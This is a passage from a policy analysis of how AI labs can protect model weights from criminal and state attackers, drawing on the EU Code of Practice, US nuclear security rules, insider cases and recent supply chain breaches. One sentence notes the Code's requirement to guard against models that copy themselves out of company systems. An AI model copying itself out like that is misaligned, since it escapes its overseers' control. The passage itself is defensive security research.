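Two of the four developers publish a line that roughly separates non-state attackers from states, one uses levels that straddle it, and one publishes no such line. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend moving up to SL4 once models can do AI research by themselves, because a state that stole such a model could speed up its own AI programme. On this view, the lower tier is suitable only until then, and governments that chose it would need to say in advance when they would reconsider.

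### The EU's Security Goal

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, but does not specify which attackers they must defend against. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, the signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

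The first two groups closely match the lower tier. The third goes further. It doesn't name states, but a leading lab would struggle to claim that it doesn't expect them when researchers, legislators and its own staff keep warning of state theft. The lab also doesn't decide this entirely on its own, since the EU's AI Office supervises compliance with the Act. Still, a company that lists state attackers in its Security Goal could mean their routine operations or their top-priority ones, and the Code doesn't specify which.

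An earlier draft, from March 2025, proposed at least RAND's SL3, which covers well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, with higher levels such as SL4 or SL5 to follow where necessary. The final version dropped the RAND levels, which gave companies more freedom but made it harder to compare one company's security with another's.

The Code treats insiders more strictly than Anthropic did in May 2025, because it has no exemption for employees who work with the weights. Under the Code, companies should check the backgrounds of people who have, or might obtain, access to unreleased weights, and guard against models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. A signatory could therefore meet its own policy on insiders and still fall short of the Code.

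The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and it ends once a company publishes its model's weights. Both exceptions make sense, but they mean the Code would have little effect on the many Chinese developers who publish their weights, even where their models are on sale in Europe.

### Turkey Point and the enemy rule

American rules for nuclear reactors have included such a limit for much longer. In the 1960s, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who intervened in the licensing case, argued that the company should have to protect them against attack and sabotage from Cuba, where the Soviet Union had stationed nuclear missiles in 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors at the time, disagreed, and in September 1967 it adopted a general rule that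 exempted all reactors from such a requirement.

The rule, 10 CFR 50.13, is still in force. An applicant for a reactor licence doesn't have to provide design features or other measures specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The AEC reasoned that protecting the country from hostile acts was the job of the armed forces and internal security agencies. It also thought it impracticable to design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons.

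Siegel challenged the rule in court, but in *Siegel v. AEC* (1968) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it. Siegel had relied on a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that barred the AEC from granting a licence that would harm "the common defense and security". The court concluded that Congress had not required the builder of a power station to prepare for war. Congress had been thinking of other matters, such as preventing the loss or diversion of nuclear material in private hands and keeping it away from disloyal people.

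Siegel's case is therefore a weaker precedent for AI labs than the rule alone suggests. Sabotaging a reactor like Turkey Point causes harm on the spot, whereas a stolen model, like stolen uranium, causes harm after it is taken away. As the court read it, Congress did care about preventing the loss of dangerous material. American regulators also apply a separate, stricter standard against theft to the few private plants that handle weapons-grade uranium.

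### The design basis threat

The 1967 rule only excuses owners from defending against certain attacks. The design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the attackers a plant must defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, issued the first version in the late 1970s. It described a small group of well-trained, armed attackers who might have help from an insider. In 1993, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in New York, and an intruder drove a car through a gate at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the DBT the following year.

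In April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger force, but kept the number of attackers and their weapons secret. In 2005 Congress told the commission to write the changes into a public rule, and to consider large coordinated teams, help from several insiders, and attacks by air and water. The final rule of 2007 covered attackers working in several teams, bombs carried by boat, and cyberattacks. It didn't require owners to stop a hijacked airliner. The NRC left that to the armed forces and aviation security, and concentrated on limiting the damage if an aircraft hit a plant.

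Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen suspected that cost had determined what went into the DBT. Their suspicion was plausible because the NRC described the DBT as the largest threat against which a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend, and that depends on what the owner can afford as well as on what terrorists can do. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff had consulted the industry on drafts of the 2003 version and had dropped some weapons that companies objected to. The commissioners also had no written criteria for what a private force could reasonably handle.

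The process made it look as if NRC staff had considered what companies were willing to defend against when they should have been assessing terrorists. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis, and the GAO didn't conclude that the industry had dictated the result. The GAO recommended assessing the threat separately from companies' willingness to defend against it. A federal appeals court upheld the final rule in 2009, with one of three judges dissenting.

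Anyone setting a standard for AI labs would face the same temptation. Labs know best what security costs and would naturally help draft it. If officials haven't established which attackers exist when they ask labs which ones they can stop, "criminals and terrorists" may come to mean only those the labs can already handle.

After 2001 the NRC also had to explain how the DBT fitted with the 1967 rule, since members of al-Qaeda were clearly enemies of the United States. It answered that the DBT describes an attacker's abilities, regardless of nationality or sponsor. Owners must stop anyone who attacks within those limits, while the 1967 rule excuses them from stopping attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. This resembles Anthropic's solution, and it means guards don't have to identify attackers before shooting back.

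A limit based on attackers' abilities has to be revised whenever attackers improve. The NRC took about a year and a half after September 2001 to issue new orders, and more than five years to complete the rule. AI labs may have much less time. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) already says that the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers has collapsed.

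### Who deals with the other attackers

The three schemes differ most in what happens beyond the attackers an owner must stop.

| Scheme | Attackers the owner must stop | Who deals with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 (2025) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and employees without access to the weights | Nobody has a duty to; Anthropic planned to cover states itself under ASL-4 |
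| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others the company expects | The company, if it expects them |
| American reactor rules | Anyone attacking within the limits of the DBT | The armed forces, intelligence agencies and police |

A reactor's owner can rely on the government for protection because an attack on a reactor is obvious immediately. Guards only need to hold off the attackers until help arrives, and a foreign government that bombed a plant would risk war. A spy service that copies a model risks far less, perhaps some sanctions and an indictment of officers who will never stand trial. The lab may not notice the theft for months, and by then nobody can retrieve the stolen weights. To give a lab similar protection, a government agency would have to be working inside its networks before the attack.

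No American agency has that task. The FBI investigates spies, and the NSA and CISA publish warnings and advice. The White House memorandum of June 2026 goes further, but it offers help only to companies that want it. Congress has not required AI labs to get licences, so no regulator can divide the work between owner and government as the AEC did. Labs may also hesitate to let an intelligence agency into networks that carry customers' private data, and foreign customers would probably be even more reluctant.

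Governments can at least require companies to report thefts that they had no duty to prevent. In its June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident", whoever is responsible. Knowing about such thefts would help a government judge how much harm the missing protection was causing.

Nobody wrote any of these rules to preserve a rival's access. The AEC excused reactor owners because it expected the military to defend the country, and Anthropic left the strongest states out of ASL-3 because it thought they had little to gain. Each rule limits what a private company must do and leaves it free to do more. The American government could take over defending every frontier lab against China without contradicting the nuclear rule or ASL-3. Under tiered cooperation, by contrast, each government hopes that nobody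 will fully defend the other country's labs against it, and nuclear regulators and AI companies offer no precedent for that.

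## Insiders whom criminals and states can both recruit

A rule about stopping criminals but not states is hard to apply to a lab's own employees. A gang can bribe the same engineer a spy service wants to recruit, and the lab often can't tell which of them he works for. The engineer may not know either, since a recruiter can lie about who the recruiter works for. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

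### Four kinds of insider

A self-interested insider wants money, a better job or a company of his own. An ideological one acts for a cause. A coerced one gives in to a threat against himself or his family, and a planted one takes the job in order to steal.

| Kind of insider | Criminal gangs | Terrorist groups | Leading states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Can pay him | Can pay him if they hide who they are | Can pay more, and offer a career or funding |
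| Ideological | Have little to offer him | Can recruit a sympathiser | Can appeal to loyalty or shared beliefs |
| Coerced | Can exploit debts, secrets and fear | Can threaten violence | Can also put pressure on relatives who live under their rule |
| Planted | Rarely have a suitable candidate | Rarely have a suitable candidate | Can train one and wait for years |

RAND's scores for bribery, extortion and placed candidates fit this pattern. An ideological insider may not need a recruiter. If he believes that everyone should have the model, he can publish the weights himself, which gives them to criminals, terrorists and rival states at the same time.

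### Linwei Ding and the question of whom he served

The best-documented case at a leading AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

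Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

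On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they hadn't proved this and overturned those seven convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). There was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. The judge thought that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" only in the last months of 2023, well after he had copied the files (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

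In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies on 19 October. One of the four, a start-up programme, had bought a stake in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If the two governments disagree this much about a case that has gone through a full trial, they would struggle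 to agree on how to classify a new one.

Prosecutors had Ding's files, his messages to investors and his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. They persuaded a jury, but not the judge, that he meant to serve the Chinese government. A lab's security team has much less evidence and has to act while the employee still works there. It therefore can't apply one set of controls to a criminal's recruit and another to a state's. Anthropic's ASL-3 avoided this problem by leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope, whoever they worked for, but these include the employees a gang would most want to bribe.

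Material stolen by an insider can also reach people he didn't intend it for. Peter Williams, an Australian who had been a general manager at an American defence contractor, sold secret hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the US authorities. The tools were meant only for the United States and certain allies. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* reports that the people the Treasury sanctioned in February 2026 over alleged ties to the broker included a suspected associate of the Trickbot cybercrime group. A lab that ignored insiders who seemed to be working for a state could therefore also let criminals obtain what those insiders stole.

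### North Korean workers with American names

North Korea has placed many workers in foreign companies by having them apply for remote jobs under stolen American identities. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a helper keeps it running so that the worker can use it from abroad. A "laptop farm" is a house full of these machines. Fortune (2025) described one run by Chapman, who labelled each laptop with the company it came from and the stolen identity used. She charged the North Koreans $176,850.

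In a larger case, two American helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in April 2026. Their scheme used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 US companies and earned North Korea more than $5 million, according to the National Law Review. It also gave outsiders access to export-controlled technical data at a California defence contractor, according to court documents cited by the Washington Times (2026). Separately, a court sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, to 60 months for selling stolen identities to North Koreans who found work at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

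These workers behave partly like spies and partly like criminals. The Justice Department, citing the FBI, reports that some have taken confidential data from their employers and some have used data for extortion. A company that discovered one of them might well mistake him for an ordinary fraudster.

The Chapman and Didenko cases also cast some doubt on RAND's view that only states can place candidates. Chapman's fee was well within the $1 million that RAND assumes a criminal syndicate can spend on one operation, and Didenko was selling identities. It is harder to hire a competent engineer who will do a real job for months before stealing anything. A government can order people to do that, while a gang would have to pay them more than they could earn honestly.

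The published cases don't show that any remote worker using a false identity got close to accessing a frontier model's weights. Most remote jobs give no access to the systems that hold them. So these workers are a serious threat to a lab's offices and documents, but probably a smaller one to its weights.

### The careful thieves are missing

Known cases are a poor guide to how many insiders steal or how good they are at it, because an agent trained by a spy service would not advertise for investors the way Ding did. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who follows Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on a "marketing spree" with the technology he allegedly stole. Judge Chhabria considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

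Prosecutors can also charge only the thefts they know about, and a government may prefer watching a foreign agent to arresting him. The record therefore overrepresents careless thieves and probably underrepresents those who worked for states. We can't use it to estimate how often gangs try to bribe AI researchers, because researchers who accept a bribe won't report it and those who refuse may not either.

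### Which recruits each defence stops

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. This leaves both criminals and states with fewer people to approach, but it works less well against a state, which can spend years studying the few who remain. RAND notes that the number of people with access matters less when there is a good restricted interface, because more people can then use the model without being able to copy it.

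Documents are harder to restrict. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many of the files were available to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him, but if his lawyers were right about access, many other people could have taken those files.

If sensitive actions need two people's approval, one bribed employee can't carry them out alone. This probably stops most insiders recruited by criminals, provided the second person checks what they are approving. A state is more likely than a criminal group to recruit a second insider or place one in the lab.

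Limits on copying apply to insiders whatever their motives, so an employee in debt and a trained spy use the same interface and neither can simply copy the model weights. At SL3, however, much of this protection is software, and a spy service is much more likely than a gang to have specialists who can help its recruit bypass it.

Monitoring catches people who do something unusual, such as moving hundreds of files to a private account. At SL3, a lab reviews sensitive uses of the weights by hand, uses software to look for odd patterns, and tells its employees that it does both. The warning should deter a self-interested employee, who has a career to lose, more than one who has a cause or whose parents are in danger. A state can also teach its agent to behave normally and can wait until he has a legitimate reason to handle the weights.

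Prison may add little to this deterrent. The recommended sentencing range for Ding was at most six months, according to Infobae, but the judge exceeded it because he thought it too low for the crime. By comparison, the Justice Department reports that Chenguang Gong got 46 months for transferring more than 3,600 files from a firm that developed missile-detection technology.

Vetting works best against people who lie about who they are. A company that meets applicants in person and checks their documents properly should be able to reject most workers with stolen identities, whoever sent them. Vetting is far less useful against someone who was honest when he was hired. Ding had been at Google for three years before he began copying files, so a check when he was hired in 2019 might have found nothing.

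Labs therefore have to repeat the checks, though RAND's two studies reserve the more intrusive ones, such as integrity tests and government-standard vetting, for higher security tiers. These intrusive checks are mainly for catching a state's agent, whose cover story would pass an ordinary check.

### What a spy service loses

Any SL3 defence that stops an insider recruited by criminals can also stop one recruited by a state. RAND points out that controls on insiders also protect against outsiders who pretend to be insiders or take over their devices, which is how many state operations work. Protecting a lab against bribed employees therefore also removes some of a spy service's access, as SL3's other measures do.

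Invented numbers help to show how much could be left. Suppose that in a given year a gang has a 1% chance of recruiting any one employee with access to the weights, and a leading spy service has a 5% chance. If each employee decides independently, the attackers' chances of recruiting enough people are as follows:

| People with access | Recruits needed | Gang | Leading spy service |
|---|---|---|---|
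| 40 | 1 | 33% | 87% |
| 40 | 2 | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 9% |

Together, the two controls cut the spy service's chance of success by about nine-tenths. They cut the gang's chance by an even larger proportion, so the service goes from less than three times as likely to succeed as the gang to about twenty times as likely.

Employees' decisions are unlikely to be independent, and this probably helps a state more than a gang. A bribed employee might bring in a friend, which helps both. But a state can choose two people in advance and work on each for years. It can give a candidate a convincing past, threaten relatives whom the lab can't protect, and have hackers do what the recruits can't. Even with enough recruits, someone still has to get the weights past the limits on copying, which is where the state's technical help matters most.

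States still have some advantage over criminals in using insiders, though it is smaller for some insiders than for others. A bribe from a gang looks much the same to a lab as a bribe from a state, and controls that stop the first will often stop the second. Placing an agent in a lab for years and putting pressure on an employee's family are much closer to being methods that only states can use.

An agent can also be useful without stealing the weights. He can report which projects are going well, who is unhappy and when the next model will be ready. SL3 concentrates on stopping people from copying the weights and does little to stop them from sharing what they know. This makes the lower tier easier for spy services to accept, since an agent can still tell them much of what governments want to know about each other's labs.

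An insider can also reveal research techniques in conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated obtaining these insights through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. Hardly any of these routes is therefore open only to states. To keep its insights from criminals, a lab has to restrict what its researchers tell each other, and a spy on the staff would then learn less as well. Securing a lab against criminals but not the strongest states is thus much easier for weights than for insights.

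### Vetting by foreign ties

American officials worried about Chinese spies may want labs to scrutinize employees with family, money or past jobs in China, and Chinese officials have the same reason to scrutinize employees with ties to the United States. A shared standard could hardly include either check, because each government would be agreeing that its own citizens endangered the other's labs.

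Such checks have some justification, because a state can more easily threaten relatives who live under its rule, and it can appeal to its own citizens' loyalty. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 have close ties to a rival state. If one in 1,000 of this group is an agent, and one in 5,000 of the others, the lab should expect 0.2 agents in the first group and 0.16 in the second. Excluding everyone with close ties to the rival would remove more than half of the expected agents. The lab would also lose a fifth of its staff, nearly all of them honest, and some might go to work for the rival. The real proportions are unknown, and the rival could respond by recruiting more people from the other group.

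Such a rule would have missed insiders in the known cases. Williams came from Australia, a close American ally. The North Koreans applied under the identities of real Americans, so a nationality check would have cleared the names on their applications. Several of the people who hosted their laptops were themselves American.

Suspicion based on foreign ties has also harmed innocent people. The FBI watched Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert, for two years after he refused to spy for the United States. Prosecutors then charged him with fraud and false statements over his work in China. The jury deadlocked, and a judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA (Times Higher Education, *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*). Researchers who expect such treatment may leave or hesitate to report approaches by foreign officials.

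The two governments could still agree on measures that don't depend on nationality. Both could ask their labs to confirm applicants' identities, look for criminal records and serious debts, and give staff a safe way to report threats and bribes. These measures mainly address recruitment by criminals, and sharing advice about them would reveal almost nothing about how either country runs its spies.

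Each government would then decide for itself how to treat foreign ties. The American memorandum of June 2026 already allows agencies to help willing companies vet their staff, and Washington would have no reason to show Beijing what those agencies look for. Such vetting could make American labs much harder for Chinese agents to enter, even though the shared standard had not changed. Beijing might reasonably see the vetting as a way of introducing the upper tier of security.

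## Suppliers and software that all attackers can exploit

A lab can vet the people it hires, but it also runs software written by thousands of people it has never met. An attacker who compromises part of a lab's supply chain may gain access to its systems without recruiting an employee, and often gains access to many other organisations at the same time.

### What labs use and what they share

Outside code often makes up most of an organisation's software, according to RAND. Developers download much of it from public collections such as npm and PyPI, in packages of ready-made code that other people maintain. Labs also buy chips and servers, rent computing from cloud companies, and pay contractors to produce training data or test models.

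Labs don't publish full lists of their suppliers, but their research papers and published code give a rough idea of which ones American and Chinese labs share.

| What a lab takes from outside | Examples | Do American and Chinese labs share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Linux, Python, PyTorch (for building and training models) | Largely |
| AI chips and their software | Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software | Partly, since export limits have pushed Chinese labs towards domestic chips |
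| Servers, network equipment and firmware (the software built into a device) | Circuit boards, network cards | Partly |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei | Mostly not |
| Data and testing contractors | Mercor, an American start-up | Probably not much |

The software that the two countries' labs share most is some of the least secure. RAND thinks AI software is probably more vulnerable than other kinds because its developers work fast and rely on code that nobody has audited. In one case, attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch with a malicious one that stole data from the machines that installed it.

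### Why a repair shuts out everyone

Anyone who finds a flaw in PyTorch can exploit it in any lab that runs the affected version. When the maintainers fix the flaw, the new version blocks every attacker from using it. They can't publish a fix that stops criminals but not the NSA, or one that protects only American labs.

A government that reports such a flaw loses a way for its spies to break into systems, but if it keeps quiet, its labs remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. It could warn its labs privately, though every engineer who knew about the flaw would make a leak more likely.

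American agencies use a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, so officials may learn of a flaw before the public does.

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old version of the software with the new one. Anyone slow to install the patch is therefore in more danger after its release than before. RAND's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that was in a widely used piece of Java software for nearly a decade. Long after the patch came out, 11 per cent of Java codebases were still vulnerable.

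Repairing a flaw stops every attacker from using it, but richer attackers can better afford to find the next one. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that the makers of the Firefox browser had long considered it unrealistic to eliminate every usable flaw. They aimed instead to make attacks so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to use them casually. The result was something like the lower tier, except that the price of the next flaw, rather than a negotiation, determined which attackers were kept out.

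### Hardware tampering

Unlike an accidental flaw, a weakness planted on purpose can require a secret key to exploit, so that other attackers can't use it even if they find it.

Planting a backdoor in hardware usually requires access to a factory, control of the manufacturer or a way to intercept deliveries. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to the secrets of dozens of countries over several decades. A rich gang might be able to buy a small manufacturer, but it would have little reason to run one for decades. RAND also cites reports that China tampered with server hardware used by American companies, though these remain allegations.

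Removing a tampered part protects only the lab that removes it. If inspectors find a hidden chip in a server in California, a similar chip in Hangzhou keeps working. A government can therefore search its own labs' hardware without its spies losing any access abroad, as long as it doesn't publish what the inspectors look for.

Criminals can still use some hardware attacks. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, and a gang could bribe a cleaner to plug one in. Anyone can also exploit accidental flaws in firmware, as with other software, and the maker can usually fix them with an update. The hardware attacks that only states can carry out mainly involve corrupting equipment during design, manufacture or delivery.

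### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In the best-known supply chain attack by a state, in 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed an infected update. The attackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to the White House. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The victims included Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, which supply many AI companies, and CISA, which helps others defend against such attacks. The infected updates had been circulating for months when the security company FireEye discovered the attack while investigating a breach of its own systems.

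Nobody has publicly established who attacked XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan helped maintain it for more than two years, gained the trust of its main developer, and in early 2024 added a back door that only the holder of a secret key could use. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ Utils. By then the back door had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

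A skilled criminal could have done this, because it needed little money and no special access. But it would have taken the criminal two years of unpaid work, and a half-second delay could have made it fail. Many people suspected a state because the attacker was so patient.

### Criminals in the AI supply chain

The attacks on AI companies' suppliers in the spring of 2026 were much faster. On 19 March, attackers compromised Trivy, a tool developers use to check their software for flaws. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, the monitoring company Datadog found that the same operation moved to LiteLLM on 24 March and to Telnyx three days later. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface.

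One victim of the LiteLLM attack was Mercor, which supplies training data and works with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have data from Mercor, but the company wouldn't say whether this was connected to the attack. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the attack affected thousands of firms and that Meta stopped working with Mercor. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the number of firms may be unreliable.

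A larger attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, followed on 11 May. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them from the French AI company Mistral. The attack also reached OpenAI through TanStack, a popular open-source library.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices. From there the attackers got into some of the company's internal code repositories and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced these as a precaution, so everyone using its Mac apps had to update the apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had taken customer data or intellectual property, or had altered its software.

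OpenAI didn't name the attackers. The security company Secure.com, in *OpenAI Confirms Breach After TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack Hit Two Employee Devices* (2026), blamed a group called TeamPCP and described it as financially motivated. If that is right, criminals got into OpenAI through a package that OpenAI had not written. No one has reported that they got close to its model weights.

### Reaching Mythos through a contractor

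Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had been using it regularly. They apparently weren't trying to make money. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

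One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used this person's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The members still had to find the model, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), they guessed its location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. A break-in at one supplier thus seems to have helped outsiders get in through another.

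Anthropic said it was investigating and saw no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment. The group could use Mythos but had not copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for hacking.

The forum got in because it happened to include a contractor with a working account. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum had got in, China must have too, but the forum's access doesn't show that. A spy service or a gang could still have recruited the same contractor. Closing the account shuts out both, though it protects only that lab.

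### How far criminals have caught up

A criminal group can now corrupt widely used software and reach many companies at once, as Russian intelligence did through SolarWinds. This was already true when RAND published its scores in 2024. In 2022, Lapsus$ breached a supplier to Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and gained access to 366 Okta customers. RAND therefore gave criminals a fairly good chance of succeeding at supply chain attacks.

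Criminals have not shown that they can stay hidden for long. Aikido found the May attack on the day it happened, whereas SolarWinds' customers ran infected software for months. A gang that wants to sell passwords can accept quick discovery because it has what it needs within hours. Getting from an engineer's laptop to the weights of an SL3 lab takes longer, so this kind of attack threatens the weights less than the laptop.

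Labs can exploit this difference by waiting before they install new package versions. Waiting a week would stop most malicious packages that researchers catch within a day, but it would have done nothing against the SolarWinds updates. It is therefore one of the few supply chain measures that stop criminals much more reliably than states. OpenAI was already introducing a rule that makes computers wait, but the rule had not yet reached the two infected devices.

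The delay conflicts with RAND's recommendation that an SL3 lab install critical security updates within two days on staff devices and seven days on the systems that serve customers. A lab has to exempt critical updates from the delay, and someone has to check that each update labeled critical is genuine.

### Which measures belong to which level

RAND's supply chain measures become much more demanding above SL3.

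| Level | Software | Hardware and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Track everything installed, block problematic programs and install updates quickly | Buy from reputable makers with no allegations of espionage; require suppliers who could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the lab; give no outside service access to the weights |
| SL4 | Allow only approved programs on devices with sensitive access; verify where all software comes from, including the packages it depends on | Audit the code inside all hardware |
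| SL5 | Use only software made in-house or vouched for by an extremely reliable source | Continuously vet all outside hardware, with advice from sources such as national security agencies |

SL3 mostly requires a lab to manage its suppliers well. At SL4, the lab has to examine what they deliver. RAND expects popular AI software to fail a strict review because it depends on so many other packages, so the lab would need to put a great deal of effort into securing it or write its own. RAND also considers network cards and AI chips a particularly large gap in hardware audits.

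The American and Chinese governments could share most of the SL3 list, but they would disagree about which makers are reputable. American officials suspect Huawei, and the history of Crypto AG gives Chinese officials reason to suspect Western suppliers. A shared standard would have to let each country make its own list of reputable makers. At SL5 the source of advice is also a problem, because no Chinese lab would accept the NSA's assurance that a chip was safe.

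### Whether repairs will use up the flaws

Fixes to shared software can make the line between the tiers unstable. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos to examine Firefox, and its next release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws the model found. No Chinese institution had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, yet anyone in China who installs Firefox 150 gets all 271 fixes. If any of those flaws was one an American spy service was using in China, an American company helped to fix it. An agreement between the two governments could prevent this only if they were willing to leave their own labs exposed.

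Mozilla expects this to continue until few flaws remain. It argues that flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all, because the model can find every kind of flaw that the best human researchers can. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. If Mozilla and Schneier are right, spies and criminals will both lose this way in, and SL3 will keep out many more state operations than RAND assumed.

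But spy services may also find new flaws faster than labs repair old ones. In 2017 the RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 unreported flaws and found that they survived for almost seven years on average. Outsiders discovered only about 6 per cent of a given stock within a year. Those figures predate AI models that can search for flaws, so the average is probably shorter now. Developers also keep introducing flaws as they write new code. Mozilla itself warns that AI could make software too complicated for people to understand, and flaws might then multiply as fast as anyone found them. Labs' AI software changes especially quickly, and much of it has no security team like Firefox's.

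An example with invented numbers shows how the two rates interact. Suppose an attacker needs a working flaw in each of an SL3 lab's two layers of defence. At first, a spy service finds one flaw a year in each layer and a gang finds one every 20 years. If discoveries are random and independent, the chance of having at least one flaw in a layer at a given moment is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the number found per year and *t* is how many years a flaw lasts on average. The chance of having flaws in both layers at once is the square of this.

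| Situation | Spy service | Gang |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws last seven years | 99.8% | 8.7% |
| Flaws last six months | 15% | 0.06% |
| Flaws last six months, but both attackers find them four times as fast | 75% | 0.9% |

If only repairs get faster, the spy service loses most of its access. If its searches for flaws also speed up, it recovers much of that access, while the gang remains far behind. With fast repairs, the line between the two attackers therefore remains only if spy services also get faster and criminals don't improve much more than spy services do. In reality, one flaw may affect both layers, which would help both attackers, but the gang proportionally more.

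### Evidence that would decide

Spy services have the most useful evidence on whether the strongest states can still break in as software flaws are fixed. After each large batch of fixes, a service can count how many of its secret flaws have stopped working and measure how long it takes to replace them. If it regularly finds replacements before the old flaws stop working, it can keep breaking in despite the fixes. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to publish these figures.

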